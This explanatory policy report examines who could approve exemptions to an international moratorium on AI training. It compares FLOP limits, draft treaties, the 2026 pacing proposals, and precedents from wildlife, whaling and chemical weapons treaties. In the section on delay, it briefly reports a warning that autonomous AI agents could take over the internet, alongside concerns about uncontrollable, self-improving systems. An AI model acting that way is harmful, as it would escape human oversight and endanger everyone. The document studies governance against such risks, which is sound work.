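# Who should approve exemptions to an international AI training moratorium

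## What would an exemption be, and who could grant it?

An international moratorium on AI training would be an agreement among states that forbids anyone from training an AI model above a set limit until the parties change or end the agreement. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers at each step. Supporters of a moratorium want to halt training of the largest and most capable models because they fear it could produce systems that people cannot control.

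An exemption is permission for a named training run, or a narrow class of runs, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. For example, a group of hospitals might want to train a large diagnostic model, or a safety laboratory might need to train a model to study how it goes wrong. The candidates for granting exemptions are national regulators working under international rules, an international body, and the member states acting together.

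No international moratorium on AI training is in force as of December 2026, so evidence on how possible approvers would perform has to come from draft AI agreements and from older treaties under which states have granted exemptions and permits for decades.

### How a limit in FLOP works

The usual yardstick for a training limit is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the number of elementary calculations that go into a run. Developers can estimate it in advance with a rule of thumb:

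FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the small pieces of data it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out the corrections to the parameters.

Suppose a developer in one state wants to train a medical model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of clinical notes, scans and genetic sequences. The rule gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the moratorium limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, this run is three times the limit, and the developer needs an exemption.

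A second way to count FLOP is to work from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training, and developers in practice get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would take about 87 days to train the medical model. A large part of FLOP's appeal as a measure is that an inspector who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit without seeing the data or the code.

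A workable limit has to count all the computation that went into a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on. Otherwise, a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^23, save the model and resume under a new name with the count back at zero. This rule matters in medicine, where it is often cheaper to train a general model further on clinical data than to build a new one. The developer in the example starts from scratch, so there is no earlier training to add to the 3 × 10^24.

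### Why almost any limit needs exceptions

The size of a training run, measured in FLOP, is a rough guide to the danger of the resulting model. Two runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could produce one model that reads tumour scans and another that writes malicious code. The company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024, and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used about twice that for its DNA model Evo 2 in 2025. Both would have needed an exemption under the example's limit, though neither is the kind of general, self-improving system that worries supporters of a moratorium. But a biology model might help someone design a pathogen, so a scientific purpose doesn't guarantee safety, and an approver would have to look at what the particular model could do.

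Safety experiments are even harder to deal with. A researcher who wants to know whether a warning sign appears at 5 × 10^24 FLOP may have to train a model with that much compute, and the result could be the kind of model the moratorium is meant to prevent.

If states tried to avoid the problem by setting the limit too high for any medical or scientific project to reach, they would also allow general-purpose models of the same size. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Lowering it to compensate would put more harmless projects above it. A limit without exceptions would have to fall between the largest harmless training run and the smallest dangerous one, and there is little reason to think such a gap exists or would last.

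Granting the medical application is different from raising the limit to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An exemption would name the developer, the data centre, the data and the maximum FLOP, and set conditions such as secure storage of the finished model. Everyone else would stay under 10^24. A higher limit would let every developer in every member state train up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP for any purpose, and the parties would normally have to amend the agreement to adopt it.

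The more exemptions approvers grant, the less exemptions differ from a higher limit. Approvers who exempt every applicant below 3 × 10^24 have in effect raised the limit without asking the parties. Class exemptions, such as one for all protein models up to 5 × 10^24, are the most likely to do this because nobody examines individual runs. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a trained model is a file that people can copy, whereas a factory's pollution stops when a regulator revokes its permit.

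### Three places to put the decision

The process would have the same four steps whoever makes the decision. First, the developer would file an application that describes the model, the data and the chips, and explains why a smaller model would not do. Experts would then make a technical finding on whether the application meets the exemption criteria. They would check the FLOP estimate, the security of the data centre, and how easily someone could turn the model to other purposes. Third, the decision-maker would grant or refuse the exemption. Finally, inspectors would oversee the training by comparing the chips' running time with the permitted FLOP, stopping the run if necessary, and testing the finished model.

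Under *national approval*, the developer applies to its own state's regulator, which decides by criteria all member states have agreed on. Other states take part through reports, audits or a right to challenge the permit, possibly after training has started.

Under *international approval*, the staff or governing board of an international body decides whether to grant an exemption. The home state would still do much of the enforcement, because the chips are on its territory. This design depends on delegation, a state's transfer of decision-making power to another body, and governments differ a good deal in how much delegation they will accept.

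With *joint approval* the states decide together, and how easily an exemption passes depends largely on the voting rule. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so a single rival government could block the medical model for reasons unrelated to medicine. A qualified majority requires more than half the votes, often with a second condition such as majorities in separate groups of states, and it removes that veto. Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline, so an uncontroversial application could go through without a meeting.

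Real regimes mix these designs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows exemptions for "critical uses" of the fumigant methyl bromide. Governments nominate the uses, an international expert committee assesses them, the parties decide jointly, and national authorities then divide the permitted amount among users. A government that would never accept an international decision on its own companies might accept an international technical finding, so it helps to consider each step separately.

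### Four tests

Speed is the time from a complete application to a final decision, including any appeal. If a developer waits too long, the delay has the same effect as a refusal. A very fast procedure, however, may not give the experts enough time to investigate.

Legitimacy is the degree to which governments and their publics accept a decision as rightly made, even if they would have decided otherwise. It depends on who had a say, whether the approvers gave reasons and whether they knew the subject. A moratorium needs a lot of legitimacy because every member gives up something valuable by staying under the limit, and a state that believes exemptions go to a favoured few has a ready excuse to stop complying.

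Sovereignty here means a state's control over activity on its own territory and over what it must disclose. Governments treat advanced AI as a military and economic asset, and an exemption application would contain details of chips, data centres and methods that they would hesitate to show a rival. A design that protects sovereignty poorly may never take effect, because the states with the most frontier developers would decline to join.

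The last test is resistance to domestic favouritism, a regulator's tendency to treat its own country's firms more leniently than it treats foreign firms, or than a neutral regulator would. If the medical model succeeds, the developer's home country gains the jobs, tax revenue and prestige, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, the harm may fall on everyone. Even an honest regulator may therefore lean towards approval. Under joint approval, governments may have the opposite bias and vote against an application because the firm is foreign.

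### What a delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly developers train and release models. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and up to 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released in 2024. At the 40 per cent rate above, that training would take roughly ten weeks. Companies publish less about their newest runs, but a few months is still a reasonable estimate for the main stage of training. The leading developers now release new models every few months, so a year's wait for an exemption can span several releases.

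The medical developer's training time depends on its hardware. With 1,000 chips, training takes about three months, so a one-year procedure would take four times as long. With 10,000 chips, it takes under nine days, and even a one-month procedure would be the slowest part of the project. If developers learned to get the same result from a third of the operations before a one-year procedure ended, the medical model would fit under the 10^24 threshold and no longer need an exemption.

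Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publicly favours slowing down, and its own recent delays, measured in weeks, give a sense of what AI companies regard as a serious interruption. It has put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. On the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, put the postponement at six weeks or more and added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model contributes to its own improvement.

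*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's September warning that AI agents acting on their own could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. If he is even roughly right, a safety experiment that waits a year for approval could produce results too late to be useful.

### Where the politics stands in December 2026

That warning came in an essay of 12 September in which Amodei called for a slower pace at the frontier. Within hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace, which is well short of a moratorium. According to ABC News in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing of models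 before release, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A ban on all training above a fixed limit would probably require more of states than any of these.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. He argued that making the risk very small will take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. On 6 December Amodei restated that he opposes a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but would back a truly global, verifiable one, though 杨 reports that he thinks such a pause very unlikely. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have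 called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Governments have moved more slowly than the companies' language would suggest. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to a *Statement* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group (Aguirre, 2026). Days later Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue",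 while the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the next summit, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's work would include sharing methods for testing models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent described a firmer result, saying that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI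 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on training or a procedure for exemptions from one.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's proposed terms.

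## What do current AI proposals say about who approves exceptions?

Most of the detailed thinking on who should approve exceptions comes from researchers rather than governments. The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's staff believe that building superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, so the coalition would probably be handling exemptions for a long time.

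### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under Article II, a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and the agreement forbids anything larger. The cap is 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training after a model's first main stage. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training.

The medical model from the earlier example uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which is over the main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, used the same amount. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities instead of its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

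The post-training limit might affect more hospitals than the main limit. A hospital group that further trained an existing open model with 50 billion parameters on patient records would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 330 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the data in the example.

Under Article II, the parties must assume that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, Article XII allows states to respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those fail, with narrow cyber or military operations. A medical developer without a permit would therefore have to rebut that presumption, even if the project were harmless.

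### Two signatures for a mid-sized run

Article IV sets out the procedure for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The government with jurisdiction over the developer reports the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. The government also gives the staff the training code, a FLOP estimate, and supervised access to all the training data. The staff can refuse the run if they aren't given enough information.

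Inspectors from the United States and China then check, at the data centre, that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

Scher and colleagues propose this two-key rule because they expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips and want each to check with its own people. For exemptions, the rule also limits domestic favouritism in the two countries that matter most. An American official can't quietly approve an American company's run, because a Chinese official has to sign too.

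It also gives each government an easy way to hold up a rival's research. Article IV doesn't list acceptable reasons for a refusal, set a deadline or provide for an appeal. A developer's government could try the general dispute procedure in Article XI, which gives the other side five days to respond. But the Executive Council would then arbitrate, and the government that refused has a seat and a veto there.

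### The medical model's route to an exemption

The technical body can authorise "carveouts" for training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Article IV.4 of the draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. For smaller runs, a carveout can create a presumption that the technical body will approve them.

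The United States and China have final authority. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which appoints and can dismiss the Director-General. Either country can veto any decision of the technical body, and the council's own initiatives need the agreement of both. The council can invite other states to join its discussions, but they cannot vote unless they become members.

An exemption therefore stands if the technical body grants it and neither government blocks it. This is close to a silence procedure, but Articles III and IV set no deadline for a veto, so a developer two months into a three-month training run couldn't tell from the text whether its permission was final.

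Suppose the medical developer is in Japan and plans to use 1,000 H100 chips. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take about 15 years to train the model, so the developer can't avoid the rules by using a small cluster. The chips have to be in a declared facility, and moving them there requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The Japanese government then has to report the run, since Article IV puts that duty on states. In practice, the government could stop the project by not submitting the report.

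The technical body would review the code and clinical notes and decide whether to grant the exemption, which the United States and China could each veto. Their inspectors would probably have to sign as well, because the written-approval rule covers all runs above 10^22 FLOP and nothing in the carveout clause waives it. If so, each of the two governments could block the medical model either in the council or at the data centre, and Japan would have no vote at either stage.

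The approved list of techniques may also be an obstacle. If the developer has invented a better way to process genetic sequences, the technical body must first add it to the list, and either government can veto the addition.

A hospital that adapts an existing model has a less certain route to an exemption. The carveout clause covers training runs above 10^24 and those between 10^22 and 10^24, but doesn't mention the 10^23 limit on post-training. The clause's general wording can probably be read to include it, and the omission may be an oversight.

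Safety experiments also fit the clause poorly, although it mentions "safety evaluations". A researcher looking for a warning sign in a 5 × 10^24 FLOP training run may be unable to show in advance that the run is safe. If the sign appeared, the technical body would have grounds to pause the training just as it produced the result the researcher wanted.

The clause is also broad because it refers to activities rather than named training runs and does not cap their size. A single exemption for medical technology could cover every hospital and drug company in the coalition. The technical body can also change the training limit itself, subject to the same vetoes and with a 30-day emergency power. The same people would therefore choose between exempting one project and raising the limit for everyone.

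### An earlier draft with fifteen votes

MIRI's researchers started from a more centralised design. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties and a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten would go to states from different regions, elected for two-year terms.

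An exemption above 10^24 FLOP would need a two-thirds vote of this council, and the Director-General would also have to judge the activity safe. If two-thirds means ten of the fifteen seats, no single state has a veto, and the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones, including the United States and China. Neither government seems likely to accept that.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have a quicker route to approval. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run would be approved automatically. The agency could extend this period as often as it liked by giving notice, but governments could appeal against excessive delay. It would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The later draft drops the 30-day default and has the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China.

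As a rough estimate of the change's possible effect above 10^24, suppose each council member independently opposes one in five harmless applications for unrelated political reasons. If two members each hold a veto, 36 per cent of harmless applications fail, compared with about 6 per cent if approval takes ten votes out of fifteen. Governments tend to vote in blocs, which would narrow the gap, but the inspectors' separate power to refuse would widen it.

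Scher and colleagues justify their structure more in terms of power and trust than exemptions. They argue that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that having fewer decision-makers makes the agreement easier to adapt. They also want to reassure each government "while sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy" and without hampering its existing intelligence work.

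That is a good argument for letting the two governments verify compliance themselves, since they already have satellites and intelligence services that a new agency would struggle to match. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide on permits, because although two governments can act fast when they agree, nobody can outvote one that objects.

### Leaving the decision to national regulators

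Other researchers would leave decisions about individual companies to national regulators, who would apply internationally agreed standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, modelled partly on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, that would certify countries for how well they regulate AI. States could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips.

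The main advantage is that developers would show their methods to their own government instead of foreign inspectors. Trager and colleagues argue that this would ease fears of leaks in countries with leading developers and let regulators respond quickly to violations. Smaller countries could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

Certification could also depend on a country's willingness to enforce the trade restrictions against others. States normally have to coordinate to punish a violator, but this rule would make punishment the default unless they coordinated to avoid it.

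The proposal is for minimum safety standards in civilian AI, so it would need adapting for a moratorium. The Japanese regulator could then approve the medical model by itself, and the international organisation would check whether Japan's regulation met the standard overall. The organisation's strongest response would be to withdraw Japan's certificate and cut the country off from AI markets. This penalty is so heavy for one doubtful exemption that a regulator could probably grant several before anyone imposed it.

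Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also keeps approval national but brings international monitoring closer to individual projects. Companies would first notify their government of very large training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe. Eventually they might need the regulator's approval before training, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

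An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise these national rules and monitor companies and computing clusters. It might start by comparing published safety policies with outside auditors' findings, and send inspectors to data centres only later. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips.

Belfield expects the extra burden on companies to be small, because a frontier run already takes months of planning and internal checks. The proposed scrutiny starts at around 10^26 FLOP, a level that several governments had adopted by 2024. The medical model would use 3 per cent of that, so it would need no advance approval. The agency would also have a duty to promote AI and spread its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. That duty might make it reluctant to challenge a national regulator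 over a popular medical project.

Both designs would preserve more national sovereignty and allow faster decisions than MIRI's draft, but they would protect less against domestic favouritism. Other governments would see how a regulator behaves over time, or learn about a particular project from the monitors, but neither design requires their agreement before training starts.

### A cap with no exemptions

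Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty contains no procedure for exemptions. It would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including their possession and use. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following appropriate regulations and safeguards.

The medical developer's only recourse would be a conference in Geneva, held at least once a year, where the parties would review the limit. The text has no voting rule for changing the limit. It also calls for negotiations on an international agency that would adjust the limit and research how to control very powerful systems, but it doesn't specify whether the agency could exceed the limit in its own experiments.

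A rule like this is simple and leaves no regulator for companies to lobby, but it would turn every sympathetic case into an argument for a higher limit.

### Approval in the 2026 pacing proposals

Much of the debate in late 2026 is about pacing, which means slowing frontier development without stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knows what pacing would involve, and warned that policymakers will later turn to a flawed version if nobody works out the mechanisms now.

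Two weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They probably wouldn't cover a hospital group training a model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

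For the companies covered, a qualified agency would block models that reached set capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Parekh explains in a second post (2026), also titled *AI*, that Amodei also considered limiting compute but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. The government could stop internal training runs as well as public releases, using a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train.

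This is a form of national approval without the moratorium. The agency would judge whether a model was safe enough to continue, so a developer with good safeguards wouldn't need an exemption. But the agency would face the same difficulty that led MIRI's researchers to use FLOP. To stop a dangerous run before it starts, it would have to forecast what the model will be able to do, and the developer may be the only one with enough information to do that.

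Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let American states go further in most areas. A company in California might therefore need more than a federal agency's approval. This arrangement would not give China or any other country a say in an American decision.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait has an exception that lets its researchers use the new model for safety and security work from the start. Anthropic decides which projects qualify. If Congress turned the wait into law, an outside official might have to distinguish this work from capabilities research, though the same experiment can serve both purposes. For instance, learning why a model makes mistakes can help researchers make it both safer and more capable.

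On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would be raised only as developers prove their safeguards work. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman name no government role or means of enforcement. That leaves open who would decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The table shows who would decide on a training run under each proposal. "Not specified" means the detail is missing from the proposal or from Parekh's account of it.

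| Proposal | Who decides | Decision rule | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors, after a report to the technical body | Both approve in writing | United States or China |
| Scher and colleagues, above 10^24 FLOP | Coalition Technical Body | Exemption stands unless vetoed; both inspectors probably sign too | United States or China |
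| If Anyone Builds It, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | International agency | Approval, or no response within 30 days unless extended | No single state |
| If Anyone Builds It, above 10^24 FLOP | 15-seat council, if the Director-General considers the activity safe | Two-thirds majority | No single state |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulator | National decision under international minimum standards | No foreign veto over single runs |
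| Belfield | National regulator | Approval before training, based on a risk assessment | The national regulator |
| Miotti and Wasil | Nobody | No exemptions; voting rule for changing the limit not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei | National agency | Block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities | The national agency |
| Altman and Brockman | Not specified | Raise limits as developers prove safeguards | Not specified |

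## How does approval by national authorities work under an international ban?

Under the plans proposed by Trager and colleagues and by Belfield, a national regulator could approve a training run without asking any other government. States have approved their own exemptions for decades under treaties on wildlife trade, whaling and chemical weapons, with results ranging from tight control to almost none.

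### Two authorities and one permit

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) took effect in 1975 and has 185 parties. It covers more than 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). The treaty bans commercial trade in species threatened with extinction, which are listed in Appendix I. Most of the others are listed in Appendix II and can be traded legally only with an export permit.

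Suppose a dealer in Ghana wants to export ball pythons, an Appendix II species popular as pets.

1. The dealer applies to Ghana's Management Authority, the office that issues permits.
2. Ghana's Scientific Authority advises whether the export would harm the survival of the species. This advice is called a non-detriment finding, and without a favourable one the Management Authority may not issue the permit.
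3. The Management Authority checks that nobody broke Ghanaian law to get the snakes and that the journey is unlikely to injure them.
4. Customs officers in the importing country ask for the permit and should turn away a shipment that lacks one.
5. Ghana records the export and sends its figures for the year to the CITES secretariat, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains in its *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).

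No foreign official has to see the finding before the snakes leave the country. Appendix I species get more protection, because the importing country must issue a permit too, so either government can stop the trade. The importing country's scientists have to find that the purpose of the import won't harm the species, and its Management Authority has to be satisfied that the purpose isn't mainly commercial.

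The treaty requires every state to name a Scientific Authority but doesn't require that authority to be independent of the government. In the United States, the Scientific Authority can block a permit by withholding its finding, but it is part of the Fish and Wildlife Service, which also issues the permits.

### What happens when other states doubt a permit

The parties check each other's findings mainly through the Review of Significant Trade, which they set up in 1992. Each case in the Review covers one species in one country, such as ball pythons from Ghana.

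Two scientific committees, one for animals and one for plants, choose the cases after each conference of the parties, which meets every two to three years. They select only a limited number of exports that seem large or risky for the species, as CITES's *Species selected following CoP18* (2020) sets out. The secretariat then asks the exporting state how it reached its findings, and a United Nations monitoring centre compiles what biologists know about the species and the trade.

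If the committee is satisfied, it drops the case. Otherwise it recommends actions with deadlines, such as surveying the wild population or setting an export quota. If the state doesn't comply, the case goes to the Standing Committee, the group of governments that runs CITES between conferences. The Standing Committee can recommend that every party stop trading that species with that state.

In November 2024 the Review had 90 open cases, 66 involving animals and 24 involving plants, according to CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species* (2025). A year earlier it had 118, according to CITES's *Overview of the Review of Significant Trade* (2023). The number fell partly because states did what the committees asked, and partly because the committees closed some cases after hearing the state's explanation.

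In the latest round, the Animals Committee chose 21 cases in June 2023. By July 2024 it had dropped seven and kept 14, including ball pythons from Ghana, Benin and Togo, and the secretariat wrote to the governments on 12 August. Exports could continue for those 14 months, and after that the governments still had time to respond. Harder cases take much longer. The Plants Committee chose Nicaraguan rosewood and a Congolese timber tree, afrormosia, after the 2016 conference, and both cases were still open eight years later.

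Compliance is mixed. At its November 2023 meeting, the Standing Committee closed ten cases and kept twelve under review. Four of the five animal cases it closed ended with an export quota, and the quota was zero for two Central African chameleon species. A state can satisfy the Review by exporting nothing, which protects the species but doesn't improve the state's scientific assessments.

Of the 90 open cases, 38 had a trade suspension in force. Eight of these suspensions dated from 20 January 1995, and more than half were over twelve years old. These ages make suspensions look less effective than they are, because the list no longer includes those that quickly got a government to comply. Togo may soon come off the list for one species, since in 2024 the Animals Committee recommended lifting the suspension on its emperor scorpions, with an annual quota of 20,000. But a government that earns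 little from trade in a lizard probably has no strong reason to pay for years of fieldwork to resume it.

### How good are the findings?

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for non-detriment findings. The treaty doesn't define "detrimental" or require states to publish their reasoning, so outsiders mostly see the findings that a committee has asked about. In the 2023 round, the Animals Committee was not satisfied with two-thirds of the animal cases it examined. It chose those cases because the trade looked worrying, so the share for ordinary permits should be lower.

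The committees have limited capacity to look further. In opening remarks to the Standing Committee in February 2025, the Secretary-General spoke about the growing workload and rising costs, according to CITES's *Summary record* (2025).

A careful finding also fails if the facts in the application are false. Cambodia exports long-tailed macaques for biomedical research, and critics have long suspected dealers of catching wild monkeys and selling them as captive-bred, a label that avoids most questions about the wild population. The secretariat gave Cambodia a list of reforms in November 2025. Eleven months later, it reported that it "cannot confirm or rule out the occurrence of fraud or corruption" in the trade (Flynn, 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*). The Standing Committee was due to assess Cambodia's progress in the first week of November 2026.

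A country's political weight may also affect whether it is suspended. The 38 suspensions applied to 18 countries, none of them a large economy. This is partly because poorer tropical countries tend to have more wildlife to sell and fewer biologists to study it. But in late 2025 the secretariat proposed a temporary suspension for India, after a visit raised doubts about the origin of animals imported by a private zoo. The zoo, founded by a member of one of India's richest families, had acquired more than 40,000 animals. Most states on the Standing Committee hesitated, and the proposal was dropped, according to Mongabay India's *CITES withdraws recommendation to suspend trade of endangered species to India* (2025).

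This dispute was about imports and fell outside the Review of Significant Trade, so it is only indirect evidence about the Review. *What happens in-between CITES CoPs*, by the European zoo association EAZA, reports that in July 2026 the Animals Committee put supposedly captive-bred animals imported by India into a separate review. The animals had come from Syria, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In that review, questions go to the exporting countries, and it is suggestive that all of them have less influence than India.

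### Japan's research whaling

The 1946 whaling convention gives national governments far more freedom. Under Article VIII, any government may grant its own nationals a permit to kill whales for scientific research, with whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must show proposed permits to the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body, but the committee can only comment on them and cannot refuse them.

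In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, which freed it from the rule, then withdrew its objection in 1986 and started a research programme called JARPA the following season. It first planned to kill 825 Antarctic minke whales a year, but cut this to 300 and later raised it to about 400. Over 18 years the programme killed more than 6,700. Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation set up in 1987. Article VIII also allows permit holders to sell the meat, and the proceeds helped pay for the research.

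Japan began a second programme, JARPA II, in November 2005, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The Scientific Committee's final review of the first programme came in December 2006. No rule required Japan to wait for that review, or to justify the higher numbers to anyone who could reject them.

Australia took Japan to court in May 2010. Nearly four years later the International Court of Justice ruled in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) that the permits fell outside Article VIII. Japan had discretion to refuse a permit or set its conditions, but whether the killing was "for purposes of scientific research" could not depend simply on Japan's own view. The judges asked two things:

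- Does the programme involve scientific research?
- In its use of lethal methods, are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

This test is objective, so officials' private motives don't decide the outcome. It is also fairly lenient. The judges did not ask whether the research was important or whether Japan had chosen the best method. They did not adopt Australia's stricter definition of science, which would have required peer review, among other things. Selling the meat didn't disqualify the programme either, as long as Japan killed no more whales than the research could reasonably need.

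JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The new objectives overlapped heavily with the old ones, so they didn't explain why the minke target had doubled. Japan also killed far fewer whales than planned, with 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season and no humpbacks in any season, yet it kept issuing permits for the full numbers and maintained that the science was still sound. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither about the programme's objectives.

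The judges ordered Japan, by twelve votes to four, to revoke the permits and grant no more under JARPA II. They also found, by thirteen to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the programme for comment. Japan had followed the review procedure for a programme that broke the moratorium every year, which suggests that review is a weak safeguard when the reviewers cannot refuse a permit.

The order covered one programme and left Japan's power to issue permits intact. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt and proposed a replacement programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. In 2015, an expert panel of the whaling commission concluded that Japan had not shown that the new programme needed to kill whales. That October, Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the International Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea, so Australia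 could not easily sue again. Japan went ahead with the programme in December and caught all 333 whales in the first season.

Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic at the same time. The judgment had cut the catch, but no one could make Japan accept a lasting limit while it could leave the convention.

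### One tonne of chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lets governments approve exceptions on their own territory, but the permitted quantities are fixed internationally. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, a few of which have legitimate uses. Doctors treat a rare skin lymphoma with one of the nitrogen mustards, and defence laboratories need small amounts of nerve agents to test masks and antidotes.

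A state may make or use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never hold more than one tonne in total for all of them. Production has limits of its own:

| Where production takes place | Most it may make in a year | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's single small-scale facility | 1 tonne, within the national total | The state |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kg | The state |
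| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg each | The state |
| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g each | No approval under the treaty |

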